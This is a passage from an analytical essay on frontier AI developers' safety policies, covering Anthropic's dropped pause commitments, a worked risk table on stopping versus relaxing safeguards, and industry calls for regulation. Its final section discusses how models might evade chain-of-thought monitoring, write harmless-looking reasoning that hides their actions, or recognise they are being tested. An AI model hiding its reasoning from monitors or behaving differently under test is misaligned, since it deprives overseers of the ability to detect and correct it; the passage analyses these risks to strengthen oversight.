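Anthropic can therefore be stricter in practice than its written policy requires. But outsiders can't count on a voluntary pause as they could on a promise, because the company can resume whenever it chooses. The pause may have hurt Anthropic less than one might expect. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. But the market's reaction to a delay of a few weeks is poor evidence of how it would react to a longer one.

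### Would stopping alone help?

Anthropic's main argument for flexibility is that the public's safety depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace of development. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose that in a given year, five careful developers each have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a sixth, careless one has a 10 per cent chance. Assume for simplicity that these chances are independent.

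| What happens | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes anything | 14.4% |
| One careful developer stops | 13.5% |
| One careful developer stops, and its customers' move raises the careless developer's risk to 12% | 15.5% |
| One careful developer relaxes its safeguards, raising its risk to 3% | 16.1% |
| All five careful developers do the same | 22.7% |

If stopping doesn't affect anyone else, it reduces the total risk by about one percentage point. If enough customers move to the careless developer, the total rises. The argument for continuing therefore depends on how rivals and customers would react. Anthropic wrote in its policy that a situation like this had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic sells products, so this forecast suits its commercial interests.

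Even if the forecast is right, it may be a reason not to stop, but it isn't a reason to run a model without safeguards that still help. In the table, a developer that relaxes its safeguards adds to the total risk, however careless its rival is. OpenAI's clause could justify relaxing them only if doing so had some other effect that offset that increase. For example, weaker filters might draw customers from the careless developer. If that lowered that developer's risk to 8 per cent, the total would be 14.3 per cent, slightly lower than at the start. A company that invoked the clause should have to show evidence of such an effect.

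The numbers also show the danger of letting each company make its own exception. A careful developer that relaxes its safeguards adds less than two percentage points to the total, and might sincerely judge that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. But if all five make the same judgement, they add more than eight points. The first company to relax also becomes a rival with weaker safeguards, which the next can cite as a reason to relax its own. OpenAI's requirement to stay more protective than the careless rival prevents the others from weakening their safeguards to its level, but it lets them get close.

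Anthropic's commitments have a different weakness. The company will delay to match its competitors if it has strong evidence that they are all careful. If every developer adopted this rule, each might wait for the others to provide the evidence first. Anthropic tries to avoid this by promising to show openly what it is doing, in the hope that others will do the same.

Critics wanted Anthropic to keep its unilateral commitments to pause, which it dropped in February 2026. In November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers also cited the dropped commitments. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark.

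In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive defends a different way to influence rivals, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees who joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. He thinks developers should slow down, but he considers pausing AI development neither feasible nor desirable.

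Amodei's mechanism could spread a safeguard that rivals can copy without giving up much. It is less likely to spread a long pause, because a company that pauses may lose the recruits and customers who give it influence. A unilateral promise to pause may not persuade anyone else to stop, but it gives rivals less reason to relax their own safeguards, since they can't point to an exception that the promising company has kept for itself.

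A law that bound every developer would make both arguments less important, at least within one country. Amodei has asked Congress for rules including mandatory risk assessments and a limit on how fast AI can improve AI. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable models may become. Supporting common rules does not settle what either company should do before those rules exist.

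### Reasoning that people may not be able to read

The developers' policies have to cover one safeguard that may lapse without anyone choosing to drop it: monitoring a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, so a monitor can look for signs that a model plans to cheat or escape its restrictions. OpenAI's monitors read Astra's reasoning for this purpose. But a more capable model may be able to solve hard problems without writing much down, or may keep incriminating thoughts out of what it writes.

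OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* allows for the possibility that monitoring a model's written reasoning will stop working. The framework has three tiers for the danger of losing control of a model. At the middle tier, a model can evade this monitoring. At the highest, people who monitor both the model and its reasoning can't reliably rule out that it is escaping their control. OpenAI uses the tiers to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but it doesn't specify what should replace readable reasoning if it is lost. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

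Some of OpenAI's other safeguards would still help. An isolated test environment limits what a model can reach whether or not anybody understands its reasoning. OpenAI's newer monitoring system begins with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity, and it also examines how the model uses its tools. Both kinds of monitoring could continue, though the automated investigators that study suspicious cases would have less evidence. Alignment tests might suffer more, because a tester who sees only good behaviour can't easily tell whether the model is well-meaning or has worked out that it is being tested.

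The most dangerous stage may come before the reasoning becomes obviously unreadable. If a model still writes fluent, harmless-looking reasoning that no longer reflects what it is doing, its monitor will keep reporting no problems. A developer that trusted those reports might give the model more access than it would have without a monitor. The developer could reduce this danger by regularly running tests that ask models to hide things and measuring how often the monitor notices.

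OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* already requires the company, when it accepts a model's remaining risk, to document the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting it might no longer hold. OpenAI could list the loss of readable reasoning as one of those conditions, with the score that would count as a loss and the activities it would stop until it had a replacement.
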